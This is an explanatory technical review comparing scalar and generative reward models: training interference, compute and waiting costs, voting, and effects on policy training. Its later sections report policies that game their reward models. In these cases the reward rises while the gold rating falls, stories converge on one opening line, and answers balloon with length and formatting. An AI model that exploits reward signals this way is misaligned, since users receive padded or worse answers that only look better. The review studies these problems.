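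ΔL_e ≈ −η [λ_e ‖g_e‖² + Σ λ_d (g_e·g_d)],

where the sum covers the other domains d. The first term always lowers the loss. The second raises it if the domains pull the weights in opposing directions. Suppose maths has the gradient (1, 0), safety has (−2, 1), and each has a weight of 0.5. The bracket for maths is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, so the maths loss rises by 0.5η even though half of the training is on maths.

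This formula does not depend on written reasons, so the same interference can occur in scalar models. The Skywork team's scalar model trained on 39 merged datasets had a slightly lower average score than the best model trained on just one of them.

Written judgments add their own problem because their length varies by domain. In Su and colleagues' experiments, maths accounted for 63% of the tokens the model wrote during training, code for 22% and safety for 15%, although the prompts were split equally among them. A training method that weights every token equally therefore gives maths the most influence.

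Their remedy, RM-OPD, first trains a separate specialist for each domain. A new model then writes its own judgments, and training makes each token more likely if the domain's specialist gives it a higher probability than the new model did, and less likely if the specialist gives it a lower one. The model gets feedback on every step of its reasoning, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the verdict. The method also reweights the tokens so that each domain has equal influence. Removing this reweighting lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in code and 2.5 in safety but barely affected maths.

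RM-OPD averaged 76.1% across 16 test sets in the three domains, compared with 72.7% for ordinary training on the mixed data. With an ordinary Qwen chat model as the base, the scores were 75.4% and 71.5%.

The evidence of transfer beyond those domains is weaker. The training data had no separate chat or writing domain, so Su and colleagues tested the DeepSeek-based models on both:

| Test | Untrained | Mixed training | RM-OPD |
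|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat, Normal | 59.4 | 58.1 | 61.0 |
| RMB creative writing, best of several | — | 47.0 | 52.3 |
| RMB professional writing, best of several | — | 46.0 | 52.7 |
| RMB creative writing, pairs | — | 67.7 | 65.0 |

The chat scores correspond to 230, 225 and 236 correct choices out of 387, so RM-OPD gained only six over the untrained model. In creative writing, RM-OPD did better when the judge had to rank the best answer above every other candidate, but worse when it compared single pairs. The paper doesn't examine this reversal.

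None of these experiments includes a scalar model trained on the same data, so they can't show which design transfers better to chat. The Skywork scalar model scored 80.0% on Normal chat comparisons in the original RM-Bench tests, but its training data included chat pairs.

### A related result from value models

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared scalar and generative value models, rather than reward models, at increasing distances from the training data. A reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a value model predicts how likely a particular policy is to complete an unfinished answer correctly. If the policy would succeed six times in ten from that point, the value is 0.6. The same unfinished answer can therefore have a high value for a strong policy and a low value for a weak one.

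The scalar value model predicts the policy's chance of eventual success from its hidden state. The generative value model writes out its reasoning, then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10 to get the prediction v. The generative model's training reward is 1 − (r − v)², where r is 1 if the policy eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. A prediction of 0.8 earns 0.96 after a success and 0.36 after a failure.

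Shan and colleagues trained both on DeepScaleR, a set of maths problems, and measured their mean squared error on four datasets:

| Distance from training data | Dataset | Reduction in error | Generative model's error | Scalar model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DeepScaleR | 20.3% | 0.053 | 0.067 |
| Mild | MATH500 | 39.3% | 0.080 | 0.131 |
| Moderate | AIME 2024 | 52.5% | 0.025 | 0.052 |
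| High | GPQA | 48.5% | 0.030 | 0.058 |

The generative model's relative advantage is two to two and a half times as large on unfamiliar data, though it doesn't grow steadily as the data get less familiar. It is largest on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, and slightly smaller on GPQA, which covers general science. In absolute terms, the gap is widest on MATH500, which the researchers class as only mildly different from the training data. Datasets also differ in how hard their values are to predict. For example, if a policy fails almost every problem in a set, even a crude model can get a low error by always predicting failure.

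The generative model's prompt included the policy's size and recent average success rate, which the scalar model didn't receive. Without these details, the generative model's error on familiar problems rose from 0.051 to 0.058, still below the scalar model's 0.067. The researchers don't report how removing them affected the results on unfamiliar data.

Shan and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation based on how much computation each kind of model can do. A scalar model predicts in one pass through a fixed number of layers. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, a single pass cannot compute some value functions, because they require long sequences of dependent steps. A generative model makes another pass for each token it writes, and each pass can use the results of earlier ones. In line with this, scalar value models in their experiments barely improved as model size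 increased from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, while generative ones improved steadily. However, the theory covers worst cases and may require more writing than a real model can produce.

The same argument could apply to a reward model checking a long proof. It gives less reason to expect an advantage in judging a letter of condolence, because extra calculation doesn't determine which letter is better. All four datasets in the experiment contain problems with checkable answers.

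## What does generative scoring cost?

A written judgment takes more time and compute than a scalar score, because the model makes another pass through the network for every token it writes. NVIDIA's researchers put the difference at more than a hundredfold in two papers, one for waiting time and the other for compute. In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues report waiting times of under 0.1 seconds per task for scalar and verdict-token models and over 10 seconds for written-judgment models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* estimates that a single written judgment needs more than 100 times as much compute. The total also depends on the number of calls, because a model that compares answers in pairs may have to run many times to rank a group.

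### Compute

The estimate in *HelpSteer3-Preference* seems to count only output tokens. The paper notes that a scalar model does the equivalent of generating one token, while a language model may generate hundreds before giving a verdict. But both models also have to read the prompt and the answers, and reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one.

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each of two answers has 500, the judging instructions have 200 and the written judgment has 500. For comparison, answers in HelpSteer3 average about 1,700 characters, or very roughly 400 tokens.

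| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total | Relative to scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, each answer separately | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 | 1 |
| One pairwise judgment | 1,300 | 500 | 1,800 | 1.5 |
| Pairwise, both orders | 2,600 | 1,000 | 3,600 | 3 |
| 32 pairwise judgments, input read once | 1,300 | 16,000 | 17,300 | 14 |

A generative model would have to write a judgment of almost 119,000 tokens to process 100 times as many tokens as the scalar model. With a judgment of 1,799 tokens, the average for the long-reasoning model in *Think-RM*, it would process only 2.6 times as many. NVIDIA's generative model has 49 billion parameters and its scalar model has 70 billion, so the generative model does about 30% less arithmetic per token. At the lengths in the example, the two would do about the same amount of arithmetic in total.

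Counting tokens understates the processor time needed for writing. A processor can read many tokens after loading the model's weights from memory once, but it has to load them again for each token it writes. A busy server can share that work among many requests, so the processor time needed depends on how the developer runs the model.

### Waiting time

Each written token depends on the ones before it, so a generative reward model needs 500 sequential steps to write a 500-token judgment. At 20 milliseconds per step, that takes 10 seconds, even if each step involves little arithmetic. A scalar model doesn't write a judgment, so it avoids this delay.

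Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, measured this difference within a single model that can either give a verdict token immediately or write out its reasoning first. The 8-billion-parameter version took 0.12 seconds to give an immediate verdict and 27 seconds to write a judgment, about 230 times as long. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the written judgment took about 460 times as long as the immediate verdict.

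*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) confirms that running time depends mostly on the number of steps. Its model replaces written reasoning with a shorter series of internal states. When the researchers made it and an ordinary written-judgment model take exactly 50 steps each, their running times differed by only 1.7%.

Published ratios vary so much partly because some compare time and others compare tokens. The survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues lists one comparison in which a generative model took 92.5 seconds per thousand samples and a scalar model took 18.7, a ratio of about 5. In another, one model generated around 900 tokens and the other generated one, a ratio of about 900. The generative model in the first comparison averaged less than a tenth of a second per sample, so it either wrote very little or judged many samples at once.

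Scalar scoring takes time too. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that scalar models with 8 billion parameters needed 1.7 to 3.9 seconds to score 64 candidate answers on one graphics card. Writing the 64 candidates took 0.65 seconds when they were short and about 11 seconds when they were long. The scalar models ran on slower software, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to them.

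Jiao and colleagues argue that a slow judge need not hold up the rest of training if the training is asynchronous, meaning that scoring and updates to the policy run separately. The developer still has to pay for the processors that run the judge.

### How many calls does a group of answers need?

Reinforcement learning often samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores them all. For a group of 16, a scalar model makes 16 passes. A pairwise model that compares every answer with every other needs 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 judgments, or 240 if it judges each pair in both orders. For 100 answers, it needs nearly 5,000 judgments even in one order. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this growth a computational bottleneck.

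With the same lengths as before, the costs for 16 answers are:

| Method | Calls | Tokens processed | Relative to scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 16 | 9,600 | 1 |
| Written judgment of each answer alone | 16 | 20,800 | 2.2 |
| Each answer against two fixed references | 32 | 57,600 | 6 |
| Swiss-style tournament | up to 48 | 86,400 | 9 |
| Every pair, one order | 120 | 216,000 | 22.5 |
| Every pair, both orders | 240 | 432,000 | 45 |

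If the generative model also generates 32 votes for every pair in both orders, it processes about 4.2 million tokens, more than 400 times as many as the scalar model. So a hundredfold difference in compute is quite possible, but most of it comes from repeated calls.

Comparing each of the 16 answers with two fixed references takes only 32 calls, and *RRC* (2026) uses reference answers in training. However, fewer comparisons give less detailed scores. If each comparison yields only a win or a loss, an answer can have zero, one or two wins, so many answers will tie.

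The tournament row applies a formula from *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026). For groups of five or more answers, the method runs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 2 rounds, with each answer in no more than one comparison per round, then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This saves few comparisons in small groups. The formula gives 20 comparisons for eight answers, instead of 28 for every pair, and 15 for six answers, which is the same as comparing every pair. A Swiss-style tournament uses earlier results to choose later pairings, so its rounds must run one after another, whereas a developer with enough processors can compare every pair at once.

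Picking the best answer takes less information than training does. A knockout tournament finds a winner among 16 answers in 15 comparisons, but it doesn't reliably score the other 15.

### Written judgments of one answer at a time

A pointwise written-judgment model scores each answer separately, which avoids the growth in comparisons. But it is difficult to train because most datasets record which of two answers is better without scoring either one.

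Song and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing groups of judgments. For each training pair, their model writes four critiques of the chosen answer and four of the rejected one, each ending in a score, without seeing the two answers together. A critique of the chosen answer earns +1 if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and −1 otherwise. A critique of the rejected answer earns +1 if its score is below the chosen answer's average, and −1 otherwise. Suppose the chosen answer gets 8, 7, 5 and 8, and the rejected one gets 6, 4, 5 and 7. The averages are 7 and 5.5, so the critiques that gave the chosen answer a 5 and the rejected answer a 7 get −1, and the other six get +1. When annotators strongly preferred one answer, a critique needs an extra one-point margin to earn +1.

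The researchers compared this model, IRPM, with scalar and pairwise models trained from the same Qwen3-32B base on the same 21,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. NVIDIA's experiments lacked such a comparison. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Qwen3-32B model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, written judgments of single answers | 76.8 | 68.9 |
| Scalar | 74.3 | 68.9 |
| IRPM | 79.6 | 74.6 |
| IRPM, average of two judgments | 84.0 | 75.1 |
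| Pairwise written-judgment | 84.3 | 71.1 |

IRPM beats the scalar model by more than 5 points on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. But on RM-Bench, the base model beats the scalar model even before training on preference pairs, so part of IRPM's advantage comes from reasoning ability the base model already had. The pairwise model scores higher than IRPM on RM-Bench and lower on JudgeBench.

Writing the critique accounts for only part of the generative model's lead over the scalar model. When Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version to give only a score, it lost 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 3.6 on JudgeBench.

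Pointwise scoring made IRPM faster to use in policy training than the pairwise model RM-R1. Scoring took 210 seconds per training step with IRPM and 560 with RM-R1. IRPM itself took 22 hours longer to train, but using it saved 61 hours of policy training. A scalar model was still faster than either.

*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) also scores one answer at a time, but its 4-billion-parameter model writes a single set of criteria for each prompt, before seeing any answer, and judges every answer against that set. When the much larger Qwen3-Max used the same method without further training, its RM-Bench accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 81.5% when it wrote new criteria for each answer and 79.8% with no explicit criteria. The trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 79.8% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. It first learned from about 2,200 judgments by Qwen3-Max, so some of its skill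 came from a larger model.

Fixing the criteria in advance might also reduce the effect of surface cues, since a long answer can't influence the choice of criteria. When applying them, the model could still rate an answer as thorough just because it is long.

### What more votes buy

NVIDIA's best generative model on RM-Bench, trained on the multilingual HelpSteer3 pairs, scored 84.2% with one judgment and 85.5% with the average of 32. In the token example, 32 judgments take almost ten times as much compute as one, which is a large increase for 1.3 points. *HelpSteer3-Preference* puts the increase at the full 32 times, but the model can read the input once and reuse it. On JudgeBench, voting raised the best overall score from 75.1% to 78.6%, and most of the improvement came from reasoning questions. The votes can run in parallel, so they add little waiting time if enough processors are free.

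For pointwise models, the first few extra judgments raise scores more than later ones. IRPM gained 4.4 points on RM-Bench from a second judgment, but only another 0.8 from the next six. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model rose from 79.8% to 81.9% with two judgments and to 83.2% with four.

Breaking ties accounts for much of this. With one judgment, IRPM gave both answers the same score in 8.2% of comparisons. That share fell to 2.3% with two judgments and 0.47% with eight. If ties count as errors and the second judgment breaks them correctly half the time, removing 5.9 percentage points of ties adds about 3 points of accuracy. A second judgment raised IRPM's accuracy by an average of 2.4 points over four benchmarks. Scalar models rarely produce ties because their scores are not limited to a few round numbers.

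More votes don't reduce style bias, as the HelpSteer3 style gaps showed.

### Writing a judgment only when unsure

Liu and colleagues suggest filtering most candidates with a scalar model, which takes less compute, and using written judgments only for uncertain, important or top-ranked cases. This is sensible for large jobs, but a scalar model that favors long answers could discard a good short one before the generative model scores it.

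*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* puts both stages in one model. The model reads two answers and first gives a verdict token, "A" or "B". It then writes a judgment only if two measures of confidence are both below their thresholds. The first is the gap between the two tokens' probabilities, |P(A) − P(B)|. The second is the average of −log P over the 20 most likely tokens other than "A" and "B", which falls when the model gives more probability to irrelevant words. The thresholds for the 8-billion-parameter version are 0.642 and 15.1.

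If "A" has a probability of 0.75 and "B" 0.25, the gap is 0.50, which is below the first threshold. If the other tokens each have a probability of about one in a million, the second measure is about 13.8, also below its threshold, so the model starts writing. If they are each about one in ten million, the measure is about 16.1 and the model keeps its first verdict. To start writing, the model adds only the word "tie" to the input and reuses nearly everything it has already computed.

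The researchers compared the three ways of running the 8-billion-parameter model:

| | Immediate verdict | Mixed | Always written |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, % | 87.5 | 92.0 | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench, % | 80.3 | 87.9 | 88.2 |
| JudgeBench, % | 65.1 | 73.0 | 72.4 |
| Average time, seconds | about 0.1 | 19.1 | 26.1 |

(The RM-Bench scores count every prompt equally. Averaged over domains, they are 79.1%, 85.5% and 85.9%.)

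Mixing the two modes cuts waiting time by 27% and written tokens by 22.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The token saving ranges from 39% on RewardBench to 6% on JudgeBench, where the model is seldom confident. The model kept its immediate verdict in 5,687 of 14,632 test cases and was wrong in 214 of those. Writing would have corrected 64 of the errors.

With immediate verdicts, the model scores 79.4% on Easy and 81.5% on Hard. With written judgments, it scores 89.5% and 87.4%. By the rough calculation used earlier, style pull is close to zero in both modes, at −0.07 and 0.10, while content pull rises from 1.42 to 2.04. The extra waiting therefore improves this model's judgment of content, while its immediate verdicts already resist length and Markdown.

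The confidence rule sometimes uses that time on written judgments that add little or no accuracy. Written judgments raise RM-Bench accuracy by 13.7 points in maths and 10.9 in code, but by only 1.2 in chat, where the mixed model still produces them about two thirds of the time. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, it produces them in 97% of cases, although they are right 61.9% of the time and immediate verdicts 62.6%. A simpler rule, with written judgments only for maths and code, would average 85.3% over RM-Bench's four domains, close to the mixed model's 85.5%.

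## Does the advantage last when a model is trained on the scores?

Training a policy takes a very large number of judgments, and written judgments take more compute than scalar scores. The extra compute is worthwhile only if it produces a better policy, which a higher score on RM-Bench or JudgeBench doesn't guarantee.

### Why a ranking test may not predict training

A ranking test uses a fixed set of answers, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones, and training reinforces whatever raises the score. Suppose a reward model overrates answers that end with a list of tips, and only one test pair in a hundred contains such a list. Fixing the fault would raise test accuracy by at most one percentage point, but a policy trained on the scores could learn to add tips to every answer.

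It therefore matters which pairs a reward model gets wrong, as well as how many. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show this for DPO. Let Δ be the implicit reward of the better answer minus that of the worse one. With the correct label, the loss is −log σ(βΔ), where β is a constant that controls how closely the policy stays to its reference model. With the label reversed, it is

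−log σ(−βΔ) = −log σ(βΔ) + βΔ.

Each wrong label therefore adds βΔ to the loss, which pushes the policy away from the better answer in that pair. These pushes will partly cancel if the errors have nothing in common, but they add up if the errors all favour longer answers.

Many training algorithms also need graded scores. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt and turns each score r into an advantage,

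A = (r − μ)/s,

where μ is the mean of the group's scores and s their standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to their size. Doubling every score changes nothing, but the relative gaps matter. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 give advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. If a reward model can only tell good from bad and gives the same four answers 0, 0, 1 and 1, the advantages are −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the third answer gets as much encouragement as the best one.

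### A lead in ranking that shrinks in training

*RRC* tests both designs as rankers and as sources of reward. The researchers trained a scalar model and a written-judgment model from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same 40,500 HelpSteer3 pairs. The written-judgment model was clearly better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but most of its lead disappeared when the researchers used each model to train a Llama-3.1-8B policy with GRPO. On AlpacaEval2, a set of 805 general requests, the policy trained on written judgments scored 31.4% and the one trained on scalar scores 30.5%. On the harder Arena-Hard v2, they scored 7.8% and 7.0%.

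The two reward models learned from the same preference labels, but the written-judgment model also learned from the annotators' written reasons. That extra information may explain some of its lead in ranking.

A pairwise model doesn't score single answers, so the researchers compared each new answer with a reference, the policy's most likely answer. The score was the probability the model gave to the verdict that the new answer was better. When the model reasons in writing before its verdict, this probability is a poor measure of how much better the answer is. Once the model has written that answer A is correct and answer B is not, it will output "A" with near certainty, whether the difference is large or small. In a related test, the researchers trained a model on HelpSteer3 to judge single answers. Of its probabilities, 42.3% were below 0.1, 46.0% were above 0.9, and 11.7% fell in between.

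But these extreme probabilities can't be the whole explanation. Using only a verdict token, without the reasoning, raised the AlpacaEval2 score from 31.4% to 32.4% with the 3-billion-parameter reward model, but lowered it from 35.8% to 35.1% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Averaging the probabilities from several written judgments also gives finer scores, yet the policy trained on them scored 30.1%, compared with 32.8% for one trained on majority verdicts. The second reason *RRC* gives is that the probability reflects the model's confidence, and a model can be very confident about a small difference.

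### Rewards from rankings

The remedy in *RRC* uses only the verdicts. In one version, the reward model compares every pair of answers in the group, and an answer earns 0.1 for each win. An answer that beats five of the other seven earns 0.5. In the other, the reward model compares each answer with a fixed set of references that a frozen copy of the policy wrote in advance, and the answer earns 0.1 for each reference it beats.

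Verdicts within a group can contradict one another, as when the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers therefore collect several votes on each pair and build a ranking by accepting the most lopsided results first and discarding any that would create such a cycle. Leaving out this step lowered AlpacaEval2 scores by 0.6 points with the 3-billion-parameter reward model and 1.9 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

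The table shows results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before answering. The first two columns give win rates (%), the WildBench column gives a score out of 100 for answers to real users' requests, and the last two give accuracy (%) on knowledge and maths questions.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
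| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Probability after written reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Probability of a verdict token alone | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins against fixed references | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against fixed references, 8 votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

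When the rewards are probabilities, the written-judgment model trains a worse policy than the scalar model on three of the five benchmarks. When they are rankings, it does better on all five. The researchers report gains from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2, but the starting figures come from different rows of the results table, and the final figures use eight votes per comparison. With one vote per comparison and written reasoning in both cases, the gains are 3.6 points on AlpacaEval2 and 3.2 points on Arena-Hard v2.

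Longer answers probably don't account for these gains. The AlpacaEval2 figures are length-controlled win rates, statistically adjusted for the judge's preference for longer answers, and the researchers report using the same protocol for Arena-Hard v2. The adjustment doesn't cover Markdown, so formatting could still have helped, though it's unlikely to explain the higher scores in maths and general knowledge.

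The table can't show how much of the improvement depends on the generative model. The 6.2-point lead over the scalar model on AlpacaEval2, with fixed references and one vote, could come from the change of reward model, the change in how the reward is calculated, or both. A scalar model's scores can also be turned into rankings, by counting how many other answers or references score lower, but *RRC* doesn't report this test.

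Counting wins within the group also discards information about how far apart the answers are. In a consistent ranking of eight answers, the win counts are always 0 to 7, so the best answer gets an advantage of 1.53 whether it is far ahead or barely ahead. Fixed references can show the difference, because an outstanding answer might beat all eight references while the others beat two or three. The researchers attribute the better results with fixed references to a more stable standard of comparison, but keeping this information could be another reason.

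### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues found that correct verdicts often come with flawed critiques. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects training. In its opening example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but its stated reason is the sympathetic answer's bulleted list. A policy trained on judgments like this could raise its score by adding bullet points without making its answers more sympathetic.

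To count such cases, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference judgment for each test pair. For HelpSteer3, it summarised the annotators' comments. For the other two datasets, it had only the preference label and had to work out reasons that would support it. Gemini then checked whether the reward model's reasons included the points that decided the reference judgment. The strictest measure, the fidelity score, counts a pair only if both the verdict and the reasons are right:

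fidelity = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons).

On HelpSteer3, the written-judgment model RRM-32B was right on 74.7% of pairs but gave the wrong reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts. Its fidelity, the share of all pairs it judged correctly for the right reasons, was therefore 30.6%. Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model prompted to judge, had almost the same accuracy, 74.1%, but a fidelity of 44.5%.

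Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B were about equally accurate on all three datasets, and the policy's reward rose steadily in training with either one. But the policy's average score on outside benchmarks kept improving when Qwen3-14B supplied the reward and collapsed when RRM-32B did.

Training a reward model on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. Their own method rewards a judgment only if a second model finds that its reasons also match the reference. This raised accuracy to 76.3% and cut the share with the wrong reasons to 29.2%. It also produced better policies. The table shows the policies' average score over eight benchmarks, on which the starting policy scored 53.9:

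| Reward model | Untrained | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

*R-Align* reports that fidelity predicts these policy scores far better than accuracy, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity and 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy, depending on the dataset. But these correlations seem to come from only seven reward models, one of which, RRM-32B, affects them strongly. Recalculating them from the published scores of the other six gives 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity and 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity still predicts better on every dataset, but accuracy is no longer a poor predictor.

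Another weakness is that Gemini both wrote the reference judgments and decided which reasons matched them. Its decisions agreed well with people's in a check of 53 cases. But when it had only a label to work from, it may have found a respectable reason for a choice that an annotator had based on length.

The policies also improved without finely graded rewards. An answer earned +1 if the reward model preferred it to a reference answer and −1 otherwise. With the best reward model, the policy's score on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 26.5 to 60.2. Graded rewards may still help, as *RRC* suggests.

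Lai and colleagues also limited length directly rather than relying on written judgments alone. An answer automatically received −1 if it was more than 60% longer than a short reference or more than 40% longer than a long one. We therefore cannot tell how long the answers would have become without the limit.

### Better judges that train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues trained policies to write short stories. At each step, the policy wrote two stories, the reward model picked one, and DPO made the policy more likely to write stories like the one picked. The training used these verdicts directly instead of turning them into scores, so extreme probabilities can't explain the results.

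The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes as labels. This "gold" model agreed with 79% of held-out labels. It then labelled pairs for training smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and later rated the policies. Half of the smaller models wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and the other half gave only a verdict.

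On human-written stories, the written-judgment models agreed with the gold model more often at every size. But when the models were used for training, those that gave only a verdict produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight pairings of reward-model and policy size. Their policies led by an average of 126 Elo points at the peak, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight pairings, the lead was larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. That uncertainty doesn't include variation between training runs, because the researchers ran each pairing only once.

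Policies trained on written judgments lost an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and reward model, the reward model's own rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold model's rating fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings aren't on comparable scales, but they moved in opposite directions, as happens when a policy exploits its reward model.

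More accurate written-judgment models did not always train better policies either. One agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of pairs after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Raychev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that reasoning which leads to the right verdicts on human-written stories may become unreliable on a policy's stories.

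Stories in this experiment could get high ratings without being varied or original. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and a verdict-only reward model of the same size, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak began with the same line. The stories also repeated lines more often than those from the matching policy trained on written judgments. A judge that reads one or two stories at a time can't detect that nearly all the stories share an opening.

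The written reasoning may not be responsible for the reversal, because the verdict-only models learned by imitating labels and the written-judgment models learned by reinforcement learning. The gold model also gives only verdicts and comes from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share the verdict-only models' preferences. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the story from the verdict-only side 42 times, close to an even split. The experiment had no scalar models, so it is better evidence about written reasoning than about the choice between scalar and generative designs.

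### When more style comes with a higher score

NVIDIA used its scalar models to train policies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and then measured the style of their answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports these results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. Hard accuracy here counts every RM-Bench prompt equally. The last four columns are averages per answer, with length in characters.

| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard | Arena Hard | Length | Headings | Bold markers | List items |
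|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | — | 62.4 | 3,020 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 10.2 |
| Multilingual | 80.0 | 69.8 | 2,946 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 48.0 | 80.7 | 3,558 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| English | 71.1 | 87.0 | 10,203 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 23.7 |

The multilingual model resists style cues best on RM-Bench, but the policy trained with it scored lowest of the three. The English model's policy scored 17 points higher, and its answers were more than three times as long and had about seven times as many headings. The three policies ranked in the same order on MT-Bench and WildBench.

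A language model judges the answers in Arena Hard, so style may have raised the English policy's score. The paper's results table gives only one Arena Hard score per policy, rather than scores with and without a style adjustment, so we can't tell how much of the 17-point difference comes from style. But style is unlikely to explain all of the improvement from training. The multilingual policy gained 7.4 points over the starting policy with slightly shorter answers and fewer lists. The Nemotron policy gained 18.3 points with answers only 18% longer, although it used more than twice as much bold text.

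The researchers also don't always regard the extra length as a fault. In their example, a user asks for a folk melody in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text. The multilingual policy supplies a tune and a short explanation. The English policy adds a guide to the notation, comments on each line of the tune, a list of software and tips for composing. The researchers argue that a beginner may find this useful and that other readers can skip it. But the guide contains errors. For example, it says that an apostrophe raises a note by a semitone, when it actually raises the note by an octave.

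Training made the English policy's answers 238% longer, even though preferred answers in the training data are on average less than a fifth longer than rejected ones. A small preference can have a large effect if the policy's score keeps rising as its answers get longer. The multilingual policy shows the same process on a smaller scale. Of the four features, only headings increased in its Arena Hard answers, and headings were also the feature that most distinguished preferred answers in its reward model's training data.

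RM-Bench doesn't predict which policy's answers will get longer by the most. The Nemotron model has a style gap of 44 points, about twice the English model's 21, but its policy's answers grew much less. RM-Bench compares a summary with a normal detailed answer, so it can't show whether a reward model keeps giving higher scores to answers of 10,000 characters. Each policy trained on prompts from its own reward model's dataset, so the prompts may account for some of the difference.

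Liu, Yao and colleagues compared reward models' RM-Bench scores with the performance of policies trained with those models and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07). The scores account for about 30% of the variation in policy performance, and the p-value is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Together, the correlation and p-value imply a sample of only about a dozen policies. RM-Bench therefore seems to give some information about how well a reward model will work in training, but not enough to choose between two models with similar scores.

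NVIDIA trained all three of its policies with scalar models and considered written judgments much less practical for training because of the compute they need. *RRC* trained policies with both designs but doesn't report the length or formatting of their answers. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same policy, one with a scalar model and one with a written-judgment model, using the same prompts and no length limit, and record how the length and formatting of their answers changed.
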